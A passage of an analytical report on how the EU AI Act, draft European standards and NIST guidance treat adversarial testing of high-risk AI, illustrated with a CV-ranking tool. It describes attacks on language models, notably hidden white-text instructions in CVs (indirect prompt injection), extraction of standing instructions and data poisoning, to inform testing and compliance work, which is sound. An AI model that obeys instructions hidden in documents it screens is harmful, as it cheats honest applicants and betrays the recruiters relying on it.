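The argument for a duty shows only that a provider needs evidence of resilience, some of which could come from others. A model supplier's test results or published research on the same converter might reduce what the provider has to do itself, but they cannot replace tests of the finished tool.

On balance, the case for a duty is stronger than the case against it wherever a trained model takes input from people with a motive to manipulate it, as recruitment systems clearly do. Article 15 omits the term "adversarial testing", which makes sense as a decision not to prescribe a method, but the provider must still show that the system is resilient to attack. Like the modest duty implied by Article 9, this duty is much lighter than the one in Article 55, and it covers only attacks that matter for the particular system.

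### What would count as evidence

Someone who thinks the Act does not require attacking the system would accept a well-argued file. For a CV-ranking tool, the file might list the relevant attacks, describe the safeguard against each and include the supplier's security documents. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a guide to checking recruitment tools against the Act, has several questions that call for such material, including which technical measures guarantee an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what limitations the system's cybersecurity measures have. The file would normally include some test results as well. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists robustness test reports covering difficult or imperfect conditions.

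Someone who reads the Act as requiring adversarial testing would expect the provider to report the results of actual attacks. The provider would have to explain what the testers tried, what access they had, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It would also have to identify the version tested and show whether the fixes worked. If it left out an attack named in Article 15, it would have to explain why.

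The number of attempts matters. Suppose testers submit 20 doctored CVs and none reaches the shortlist. If the attempts are independent, a tool with a true attack success rate of 14% would still pass that test about one time in twenty. With 300 attempts, a tool with a true rate of 1% would pass about as often. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

A provider that has only written documentation is taking a legal risk. Good results from adversarial testing would satisfy both those who think the Act requires such testing and those who don't. Lewis Silkin recommends testing regularly at every stage of a system's life and recording the process and decisions, because this helps a company show that its measures were appropriate. This is prudent even if a company's lawyers think the Act does not strictly require it.

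### Criticism of Article 15

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine how the Act's terms differ from those of machine-learning research. Researchers usually distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, and the Act puts the first largely under cybersecurity. A data scientist asked for a "robustness test" could therefore easily run the wrong one. The phrase "model flaws" is also ambiguous because the Act doesn't define it. It could mean weaknesses that attackers exploit, which would add a broad catch-all to paragraph 5, or ordinary defects, which would overlap with paragraph 4.

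Nolte and colleagues want their analysis to inform harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and the benchmarks that Article 15(2) calls for. All three are realistic places to settle the vocabulary because none requires lawmakers to amend the Act. The Commission could also use its guidelines to state explicitly whether a provider must test its system by attacking it, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

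Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets general objectives without metrics or limits for what is acceptable. They argue that testers cannot assess robustness in the abstract, because they must know which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

They illustrate this with two earlier studies of medical image classifiers. One team, working on kidney cancer, attacked its classifier with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. It measured the attack success rate and how well the classifier separated positive from negative cases before and after the attacks. The other team trained a system to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, with no adversarial attacks. Both teams were testing robustness, but neither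 could have learned what it needed to know from the other's test.

Tamponi and colleagues note that resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. This comparison helps interpret the phrase "where appropriate". By the same reasoning, a CV-ranking tool needs adversarial testing because applicants control its input and gain from manipulating its rankings.

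Their main proposal is to add field-specific standards to the general ones. For each field, a catalogue would list the disturbances a system might face, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could contribute methods and experience to it between official updates.

The repository could help a small recruitment firm that doesn't know where to start. But providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass, and attackers could consult the same list. Tamponi and colleagues also call for an exhaustive catalogue while accepting that nobody can identify every risk, so any such list would work better as a minimum than as a complete test plan. Schnitzer and colleagues made much the same point about their own list of risk sources.

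### Products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act

Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and hardware that can connect to a network or another device. It would normally cover a lift-door camera with a network connection and CV-ranking software that customers install, but it may not cover a CV-ranking tool offered only as a website. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

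Products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through that Act, on certain conditions. One condition is that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, its formal statement that the product meets the law, demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. A company therefore cannot use a general security certificate to avoid the AI-specific requirements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* states that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant.

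The Cyber Resilience Act is more explicit about testing, requiring manufacturers to carry out effective and regular tests and reviews of their products' security. That requirement doesn't use the term "adversarial testing" either, but a manufacturer that has identified doctored CVs as a security risk would struggle to justify leaving them out of its tests. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy only the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, so the manufacturer still has to meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

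## What do the draft European standards tell providers to test?

Articles 9 and 15 leave most decisions about testing to the provider, and the European Union expects technical standards to fill in the detail. The draft standard on cybersecurity has a part on adversarial testing and another on red teams, which the Act's high-risk requirements don't mention. Providers won't have to follow the standard even when it is finished.

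### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests to add technical detail to a law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI writes a draft and sends it to the members for comments and a vote, a stage called the enquiry. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews the finished standard and, if it approves, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

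The legal benefit depends on that reference. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, systems developed in line with a cited standard have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities initially assume they meet the law. For example, if an authority doubts that a CV-ranking tool was tested enough, it has to show what is wrong when the provider followed a cited standard on testing. Otherwise, the provider has to explain why its choice of tests was good enough.

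In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers. A provider that follows a standard on record-keeping therefore gets no presumption of conformity when an authority asks about doctored CVs.

Following the standards is voluntary. The European Commission's FAQ page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes harmonised standards as something that providers "can" use. A large company with its own security researchers may prefer its own methods, but a ten-person recruitment firm will probably follow the standards because it lacks the expertise to defend its own test plan to an authority.

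### Where the three standards stand

Of the three standards that matter most for testing, only EN 18286 is finished. It covers quality management, the procedures and responsibilities through which a company makes sure it follows the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference to the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who apply it are presumed to conform with Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management.

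Draft EN 18286 helps with testing only indirectly. The October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* reproduces in part, has a clause on verification and validation and an annex on how the standard relates to the others. A firm could use it to decide who approves a test plan and where the results go. Following the standard does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 9 or Article 15, so a firm with excellent procedures could still be in breach if its tests are poor.

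The other two are drafts, as the letters "pr" in their names indicate:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, and cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026; German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

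The German dates come from *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue page from DIN, the German standards body. The dates for the cybersecurity draft come from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. In September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed both drafts as under development. Each draft carries a warning that it may change without notice.

Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* summarises an October 2025 announcement in which the standards bodies allowed AI drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, aiming to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, will miss that target even if the January date holds. EN 18286 took effect about three months after adoption. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would give a presumption of conformity from about April 2027, some seven months before the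 requirements start to apply to CV-ranking tools. That is enough time to write up existing tests in a new format, but probably too little for a provider that has not yet tested anything.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the drafts are, because the free samples contain the contents list, the introduction and some of the definitions, but not the clauses that set the requirements. DIN sells its edition of prEN 18228 from €173.40. In October 2026, following rulings by the European Court of Justice, the Commission proposed free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness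 about how the AI standards are developed.

### How prEN 18282 works towards a test

The cybersecurity draft supports Article 15(5) of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attackers. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) limits the draft to weaknesses specific to AI. Providers must cover ordinary security, such as protecting servers and passwords, by other means.

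The contents list sets out a sequence of steps. Clause 6 covers the system's circumstances, including where it will operate and which of its parts need protection. Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, clause 8 covers threats, and clause 9 covers deciding which risks are relevant and whether to accept them. Clause 10 covers measures, clause 11 testing and clause 12 documentation.

A CV-ranking tool shows why the order makes sense. One circumstance is that strangers can upload files. A vulnerability is that the language model cannot reliably tell a CV's contents from instructions. The threat is an applicant who hides instructions in a CV, and the risk is that an honest applicant loses an interview. One measure could be to discard invisible text. The earlier steps give the firm a reason to begin its tests with white text on a white page.

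Clause 10 closely follows the Act's wording. It divides each of the five items in Article 15, from data poisoning to model flaws, into the Act's five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines "control", the vaguest of these words, as limiting or containing the consequences of an attack. For the CV tool, that could mean capping how many places one suspicious CV can rise in the ranking.

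A sixth heading, on threats related to generative AI models, has no counterpart in Article 15. It has no subdivisions and takes up about a page according to the contents list, compared with two to three pages for data poisoning. The drafters have recognised that language models bring problems of their own, but they still organise the document mainly around the older categories.

### The testing clause

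Clause 11 is about three pages long. The left column below lists its main headings. The examples in the right column only illustrate what such tests could involve, and the clause itself may specify something different.

| Heading in prEN 18282 | Possible example for a CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | Repeat the tests when the supplier updates the language model |
| Poisoning resistance testing | Add doctored records to a copy of the training data and see whether rankings change |
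| Adversarial testing | Submit weak CVs with hidden or misleading text |
| Confidentiality testing | Try to extract other applicants' details |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Check whether a very long CV makes the model lose track of the job requirements |
| Composite and red-team testing | Combine a stolen recruiter password with a doctored CV |
| Acceptance criteria | Decide what attack success rate is low enough |

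These headings weaken the argument that providers have no duty to run adversarial tests because lawmakers left the term "adversarial testing" out of the high-risk requirements. The experts whom the Commission asked to give Article 15 technical detail evidently think that adversarial testing belongs there. Their view does not bind courts, and clause 11 does not bind a provider that ignores the standard. Still, once the Official Journal cites a standard containing clause 11, a provider that has run no adversarial tests will find it harder to argue that nobody expected them.

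Adversarial testing is the only type of test with its own subheadings. They cover general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

How much the attacker knows can change a test's result completely, and testers usually distinguish three levels. In a black-box test, the attacker knows only what an ordinary applicant knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the model, including the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect. In a grey-box test, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which company's model the tool uses.

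The same tool might resist 98% of black-box attacks and fail against half of the white-box ones, so a report is nearly useless if it omits how much access the attacker was assumed to have. The realistic assumption depends on the product. If the provider built its tool on a model that anyone can download, applicants can practise attacks on that model, and a black-box test would overstate the tool's robustness.

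The heading on acceptance criteria could be the most important, because Article 9 requires thresholds but doesn't specify any. According to its scope, the draft will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. These could be numbers or a procedure for each provider to set its own. A single number would be hard to justify across lift doors, exam marking and border control, so a procedure seems more likely.

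### What the cybersecurity draft's definitions settle

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", compared with a typical or expected one, that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. This definition comes from research on image recognition, where changing a few pixels can make a model mistake one object for another. It is narrower than the Act, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A CV with three added paragraphs of false experience would fit the Act's description, but the change is too large to be called a small perturbation.

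Other definitions in the draft cover most of what is missing. Model evasion is an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on a specific input or class of inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name. In direct injection, the attacker includes instructions in the input, as when an applicant types "recommend me" into a recruitment chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions into material that the system processes later, such as a document or web page. White text in a CV counts as indirect injection because the recruiter who runs the tool neither wrote nor saw it.

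A provider should therefore plan its tests around all of the definitions. A firm that read only the entry on adversarial examples might test spelling changes and leave out the attack that applicants are most likely to try. How well any of these definitions fits an attack on a model's reasoning depends on what such attacks look like in practice.

The draft also explicitly defines confidentiality attacks to include copying a model by querying it, which had been in doubt, and extracting a system's standing instructions. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, but the draft extends the term to data that the system consults while running. Under the draft, tampering with the CV tool's database of vacancies would count as data poisoning, even after the model's training has ended.

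Two of the draft's principles affect how strict the tests have to be. The first is that providers cannot eliminate every cybersecurity risk and should aim for an appropriate level of resilience. This supports the sensible reading of Article 15(5) over the literal one, which seems to demand complete resistance. The second is that if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

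Small firms will need that second principle. A company that rents a language model over the internet cannot run white-box tests, because the supplier keeps the model's internals secret. It could instead run many more black-box attacks, and run both kinds of test on a similar open model. But providers could also use the principle as an excuse. Anyone who hires a specialist can run white-box tests on a downloadable model, so a provider that calls them unattainable may only mean that they are expensive. Whether providers get away with this will depend largely on how closely anyone checks their justifications.

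### Testing in prEN 18228

The risk management draft supports Article 9 and treats testing more generally. Its clause 8 has four parts: general requirements, the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and test monitoring and reporting. None of these headings mentions attacks. The clause comes after risk evaluation and before risk control, which fits the Act, under which testing should help a provider choose its risk management measures. A later heading covers checking that the measures work.

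CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines a test plan as a description of the objectives of the tests, the means of achieving them and the schedule. The plan goes into the provider's risk management file. For the CV tool, the plan might be for two testers to submit 300 doctored CVs in March to find out whether the new PDF converter stops hidden instructions. A completion report then summarises the testing and may include statistical analysis. A note adds that real-world testing can examine usability as well as performance.

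Some of the draft's definitions are broader than they appear. A provider can "test" a design specification or a user guide, for example. "Verification" means confirming that a system meets its requirements, and the evidence may come from inspection, calculation or document review as well as from tests. A provider could therefore meet the draft's definition by verifying its defence against prompt injection without running the system. As under Article 9, that may be enough for a filter that deletes white text, but not for a language model's response to persuasive sentences.

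According to one note, reasonably foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", which bears directly on whether Article 9 covers hostile behaviour. A provider could no longer argue that misuse means only honest mistakes, such as a recruiter misreading a score. The note does not fully settle the case of the applicant with the doctored CV, because the note before it refers to the behaviour of "all types of relevant users", and an applicant who never opens the tool may not be a user. As with Article 9 itself, the provider gains little from showing that the applicant falls outside the wording.

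The draft measures a provider's decisions against the state of the art, which another note describes as what people currently and generally accept as good technical practice. According to the note, this does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The maker of a CV-ranking tool, for example, would not have to reproduce every attack that a university published last month. That is reasonable, since many attacks work only in the researchers' own set-up and a small firm cannot try them all.

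Attackers can use a method before the profession accepts it as mature. A trick for fooling recruitment software could spread among applicants within days, while good practice in testing for it takes a year to develop. The note should not excuse a provider from testing in that situation, because it concerns the maturity of techniques and does not change the duty to deal with known risks. Once newspapers have described the trick, the provider has to test for it, even if the only available test is crude.

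The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so a firm must decide for itself whether, for example, a 1% attack success rate is good enough.

### Guidance that providers can use now

Providers who do not want to wait can use a free guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency. AESIA (2025) wrote it as part of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements, and last revised it in December 2025. The guide is not binding, gives no presumption of conformity and predates the Omnibus. It is useful because it comes from a supervisor and contains practical measures. Its two running examples are a system that decides on applications for public aid and one that records employees' attendance using facial recognition.

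Its most useful measure combines a red team with automated tests. In the public aid example, one team builds the model and a second team attacks it. The attackers turn known attacks into automated tests, which run again every time the builders change the model. They also add new attacks as they emerge. A CV-ranking firm could copy this directly. It would catch a common failure, in which fixing one weakness brings back another that the firm thought it had fixed.

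The guide also recommends penetration tests in which testers try to make the model err, reconstruct its training data or copy it. It names free software for these tests, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. To counter poisoning, it suggests STRIP, a technique in which testers alter inputs in a controlled way and watch how much the outputs vary. Testers can spot a photograph that contains a hidden trigger because the model's output tends to stay the same however much they change the rest of the picture.

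For AESIA, attackers include legitimate users who exploit a system for improper ends, such as extracting earlier users' queries, and insiders whose permissions are too wide. Under that reading, a recruiter who manipulates the CV tool falls within Article 15.

A provider would do well to attack each defence the guide recommends and keep it only if it withstands the attacks. The guide recommends defensive distillation, which trains a model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated this method in 2017 with stronger attacks. Many of the guide's other techniques were designed for image classifiers and similar models. For up-to-date threats to language models, it refers readers to lists by the security organisation OWASP.

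ETSI, the third European standards body, has published two documents that cover similar ground. EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk. It requires developers to test what they release as part of a security assessment. One of its checks is whether a model's outputs would let users work out non-public details of the model or its training data. A tester could ask a recruitment chatbot in fifty different ways to justify its answers and look for fragments of its standing instructions in the replies. EN 304 223 is a finished European standard, but complying with it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it for that purpose.

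The other document, TR 104 066, is a technical report that describes methods for testing the security of AI but imposes no requirements. One method is differential testing, in which the tester gives the same input to several models built for the same task and investigates where they disagree. This is helpful when nobody knows the correct output. A recruiter cannot prove that a CV deserves 71 points rather than 74, but if two models give it about 70 and a third gives it 95, the tester has a discrepancy to investigate. The method fails when all the models share a weakness, which may happen if their makers started from the same general-purpose model.

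## Who checks the tests, and on what evidence?

Under the AI Act, nobody outside the company has to look at the tests for most high-risk systems before release. The maker of a CV-ranking tool, for example, assesses its own work, whether or not it follows a European standard. Only a few kinds of system need an outside assessor. For the rest, the Act relies on national authorities, which can ask for the evidence later.

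### The two routes in Article 43

One route is internal control, described in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and plans for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Annex VI doesn't prescribe any tests, and the person who ran the provider's tests may also judge the results.

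The other route, in Annex VII, uses a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to carry out assessments. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can ask for more evidence or further tests. The notified body must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model, including its weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

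The route depends on the kind of system, as Article 43 in Osborne Clarke's amended text shows:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment | Internal control |
| Biometric systems, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, with standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts | The procedure in the product's own law |

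These biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. The provider of a system that picks out banned fans on a football stadium's cameras, for example, would need a notified body today, because the standards on testing are still drafts. If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules instead, called "common specifications". If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use the system, the market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, acts as the notified body.

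The standards are therefore less voluntary for the stadium firm than for the CV firm. If the CV firm ignores them, it loses the presumption of conformity but still assesses itself.

For lifts and other Annex I products, the assessment under the product's own law must include the AI requirements. The amended text on EUR-Lex also applies the parts of Annex VII on extra tests and access to the model. A notified body assessing a lift could ask for more adversarial tests of the door camera, but no outsider would have to approve the CV tool's tests. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements to avoid it.

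A body qualified to inspect lifts may not know how to attack an image classifier. The Official Journal of the European Union text therefore uses a list of codes for products, biometric uses and underlying technologies to limit each body's approval to the systems it is competent to assess. Bodies approved under existing product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements start to apply to the products those laws cover.

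### What the technical file must contain

Under either route, the main evidence is the technical documentation. On testing, Annex IV requires:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data used;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other high-risk requirements, and for potentially discriminatory effects;
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
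- the cybersecurity measures in place.

The file must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate, describe the risk management process and list the harmonised standards applied. If the provider applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements.

Annex IV doesn't mention attack success rates, but they fit under metrics for "compliance with other relevant requirements", because Article 15 requires resilience to attack. Annex IV also requires "all" test reports, so if a CV-ranking tool fails four rounds of testing and passes the fifth, the provider can't include only the fifth report. Dates help an authority check the order of events. For example, a test plan dated March with a 1% limit, followed by results dated April, is good evidence that the firm set the limit before it had the results.

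Smaller companies may provide the same elements in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design and notified bodies have to accept. How much detail they give on testing will depend on that form. Every provider must keep the documentation for 10 years after release, but the minimum for logs the system generates in use is only six months.

### How an assessor might verify compliance

Annex IV lists what to record, but assessors also need to know what to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a December 2025 paper by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, matches the Act's requirements to practical checks. The researchers grouped the requirements under 11 headings, seven from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and four covering quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these into 48 narrower requirements and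 assigned 66 verification methods, drawing on international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and academic research.

The researchers classify 53 of the 66 methods as controls, which check procedures and documents, and 13 as tests, which examine how the system behaves. They also label each method by whether it targets data, models, processes or the final product.

Red teaming is one of the 13 tests and the only method listed under "robustness to attacks", which falls under Article 15. It targets processes and the final product, so it covers attacks on the whole system but not on the model alone, such as white-box attacks that use the model's weights.

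Under the instruction, assessors examine whether anyone conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. A firm could answer yes after a single afternoon of testing, so an assessor would also have to ask for details of the attacks.

The researchers applied their scheme to a system that Scania, the Swedish vehicle maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Their red-teaming entry lists tests with synthetic attacks, including manipulated versions of the messages that synchronise the vehicle's clocks. The entry doesn't give the number of attempts or the attack success rate. It shows where red teaming fits in an assessment but gives little guidance on how much is enough.

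The researchers acknowledge that their scheme is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They warn that organisations, sectors and countries may check the same legal duty in very different ways. A shared list of methods reduces that risk, but two assessors could use the same list and accept very different amounts of testing.

### When the provider cannot inspect the model

Many providers build on a model they rent from another company over the internet. They usually can't see its weights, training data or full reasoning trace, but their technical file must still explain how they used other companies' pre-trained components.

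Since the Omnibus, the written agreement on information and access required by Article 25(4) has explicitly covered AI models, so a model developer can no longer avoid it by arguing that it supplies neither a tool nor a component. But Article 25(4) doesn't list what the supplier must hand over. A CV-ranking firm might ask for details of known prompt injection weaknesses and permission to attack the model. The supplier might reply that ordinary paid access is enough, and under Recital 88 suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. A small firm has little bargaining power. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may publish template contract terms, but these will be voluntary.

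Article 25(2) is more specific, but it applies only when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that is already high-risk. For example, a recruitment firm might repurpose a general office chatbot to rank CVs. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where relevant, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A CV-ranking firm could still use these disclosure and access requirements as a starting point for its own agreement under Article 25(4).

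Article 53(1)(b) applies to developers of general-purpose models. They must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's architecture, input formats and acceptable uses. For testing, that leaves considerable gaps:

| What a tester would want | What Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII provide |
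|---|---|
| The model's weights | No right of access |
| The training data | A description of its type, origin and preparation, where applicable |
| The full reasoning trace | Not mentioned |
| Results of the developer's own adversarial tests | Not mentioned |
| Warning before the model changes | Up-to-date documentation, but no notice period |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to document their adversarial testing. That documentation is for the authorities, and a CV-ranking firm has no automatic right to see it.

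Without the weights and training data, a firm testing a supplier's CV-screening model is limited to black-box attacks and can't search the data for poisoned records. If the supplier also hides the reasoning trace, the firm can see that a doctored CV received a high score but not the steps the model wrote before giving it. The firm would have the weights if it used a downloadable model, but the developer of a free and open-source model with published weights doesn't have to provide the Article 53(1)(b) documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

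A national authority that can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 75*. An authority could therefore learn of a weakness that the model's supplier never disclosed to the provider under investigation.

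### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition reproduced by AGORA covers a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the intended purpose also counts, such as selling a CV-ranking tool to help choose which staff to make redundant.

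Model updates are harder to classify. Suppose the supplier replaces the language model behind the CV tool, and the new version follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored. The provider needs a new assessment if it had not planned for the change, but it has a better argument that none is needed if it had planned for updates and described how it would test them. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider can't know whether an update affects compliance until it has repeated the attacks, so its agreement with the supplier should require notice of new versions.

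An assessment by internal control has no expiry date, but a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. The provider needs a reassessment to extend it.

### What authorities can demand, and the fines

After release, a market surveillance authority can demand full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. Under *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it can also obtain source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not specify whether source code includes a model's weights, which are more useful than the code to someone attacking a language model.

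Market surveillance authorities can test a system themselves instead of relying on the provider's tests. The EU's general law on market surveillance lets them acquire products under a cover identity and examine them, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. For example, an inspector could sign up for the CV tool as an ordinary employer and submit doctored CVs. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests.

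If the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises the system. Exceptions include Annex I products and systems for critical infrastructure. The Office can order access and explanations, enter premises and question staff.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. Providers that breach their duties, including the testing requirements, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The same ceiling applies to suppliers that breach Article 25(2) or 25(4). The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Prohibited practices carry the highest maximum, €35 million or 7%. A separate provision covers developers of general-purpose models that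 breach Article 53, with fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

The lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized companies. A recruitment software firm with an annual turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for inadequate testing.

### Does self-assessment encourage easy tests?

Under internal control, the provider designs the tests and judges the results. A provider of CV-ranking software could try 20 crude attacks from an old public list, see them all fail and sign the EU declaration of conformity. No outsider has to check before release whether its pass threshold was appropriate.

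Defenders of self-assessment can reply that the firm must keep its evidence for 10 years. An authority can compare the tests with attacks that were well known when the firm ran them, and it can order the firm to fix the tool or take it off the market. Losing its only product would hurt a firm far more than a €60,000 fine. Anyone can complain to an authority, including a competitor that has found a way to fool the tool.

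This deters firms from omitting or falsifying reports more than it deters them from running weak tests. A missing report is easy to prove, whereas a firm that made only 20 test attempts can defend that number as reasonable. Deterrence also depends on someone noticing the harm. A lift door that injures a passenger will prompt an investigation, but an honest applicant who loses an interview to someone with hidden text in their CV will probably never find out.

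Liability has the same weakness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates only for injury, property damage and loss of data, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other law, such as national discrimination law. The national authorities are behind schedule and may also be short of capacity at first.

On balance, the objection is convincing for recruitment tools and weaker for products whose failures are visible. Outside assessment would help, though imperfectly, because the provider can choose its notified body and pays for the work. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to recruitment and the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Authorities could supply evidence by attacking a sample of self-assessed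 tools and publishing how many fail.

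## What does NIST recommend on adversarial testing?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends evaluating the security of AI systems but gives almost no detail on how. NIST gives more specific advice in a companion document for generative AI and in a catalogue of attacks, and it has published the results of some of its own tests. Following this advice is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

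### The framework's testing items

The framework's recommendations are short statements of what an organisation should achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) numbers them under the four functions and explains that they are not a checklist, so an organisation may adopt only some of them. These six matter most for testing before release:

| Item | What NIST recommends | What the organisation decides |
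|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers | Whether anyone from outside takes part |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of that finding | Which tests to run, and how many |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Show that the system is safe, can fail safely and stays within the organisation's risk tolerance | How much risk to tolerate |
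| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Which attacks to try, and what result is good enough |
| MEASURE 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context | What counts as an explanation |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to proceed | Which results should stop a release |

MEASURE 2.7 comes closest to adversarial testing, but none of the six items mentions attackers or red teams. A firm could check the passwords on its CV-ranking tool and write that it had evaluated security. The explanatory note in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* makes such a narrow reading hard to defend, because it lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. The note also describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events or, if it can't, degrade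 safely.

Under MEASURE 1.3, an assessor can be a colleague from another team. This still goes further than the AI Act's internal control procedure. NIST recommends independent review because it can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

Two other items help a firm that can't test everything. MEASURE 1.1 recommends documenting any risk that the organisation will not or cannot measure. A firm that rents its language model could note, for example, that it has not searched the training data for poisoned records. MEASURE 2.3 recommends demonstrating performance in conditions similar to actual use, which favours testing the whole system over the model alone.

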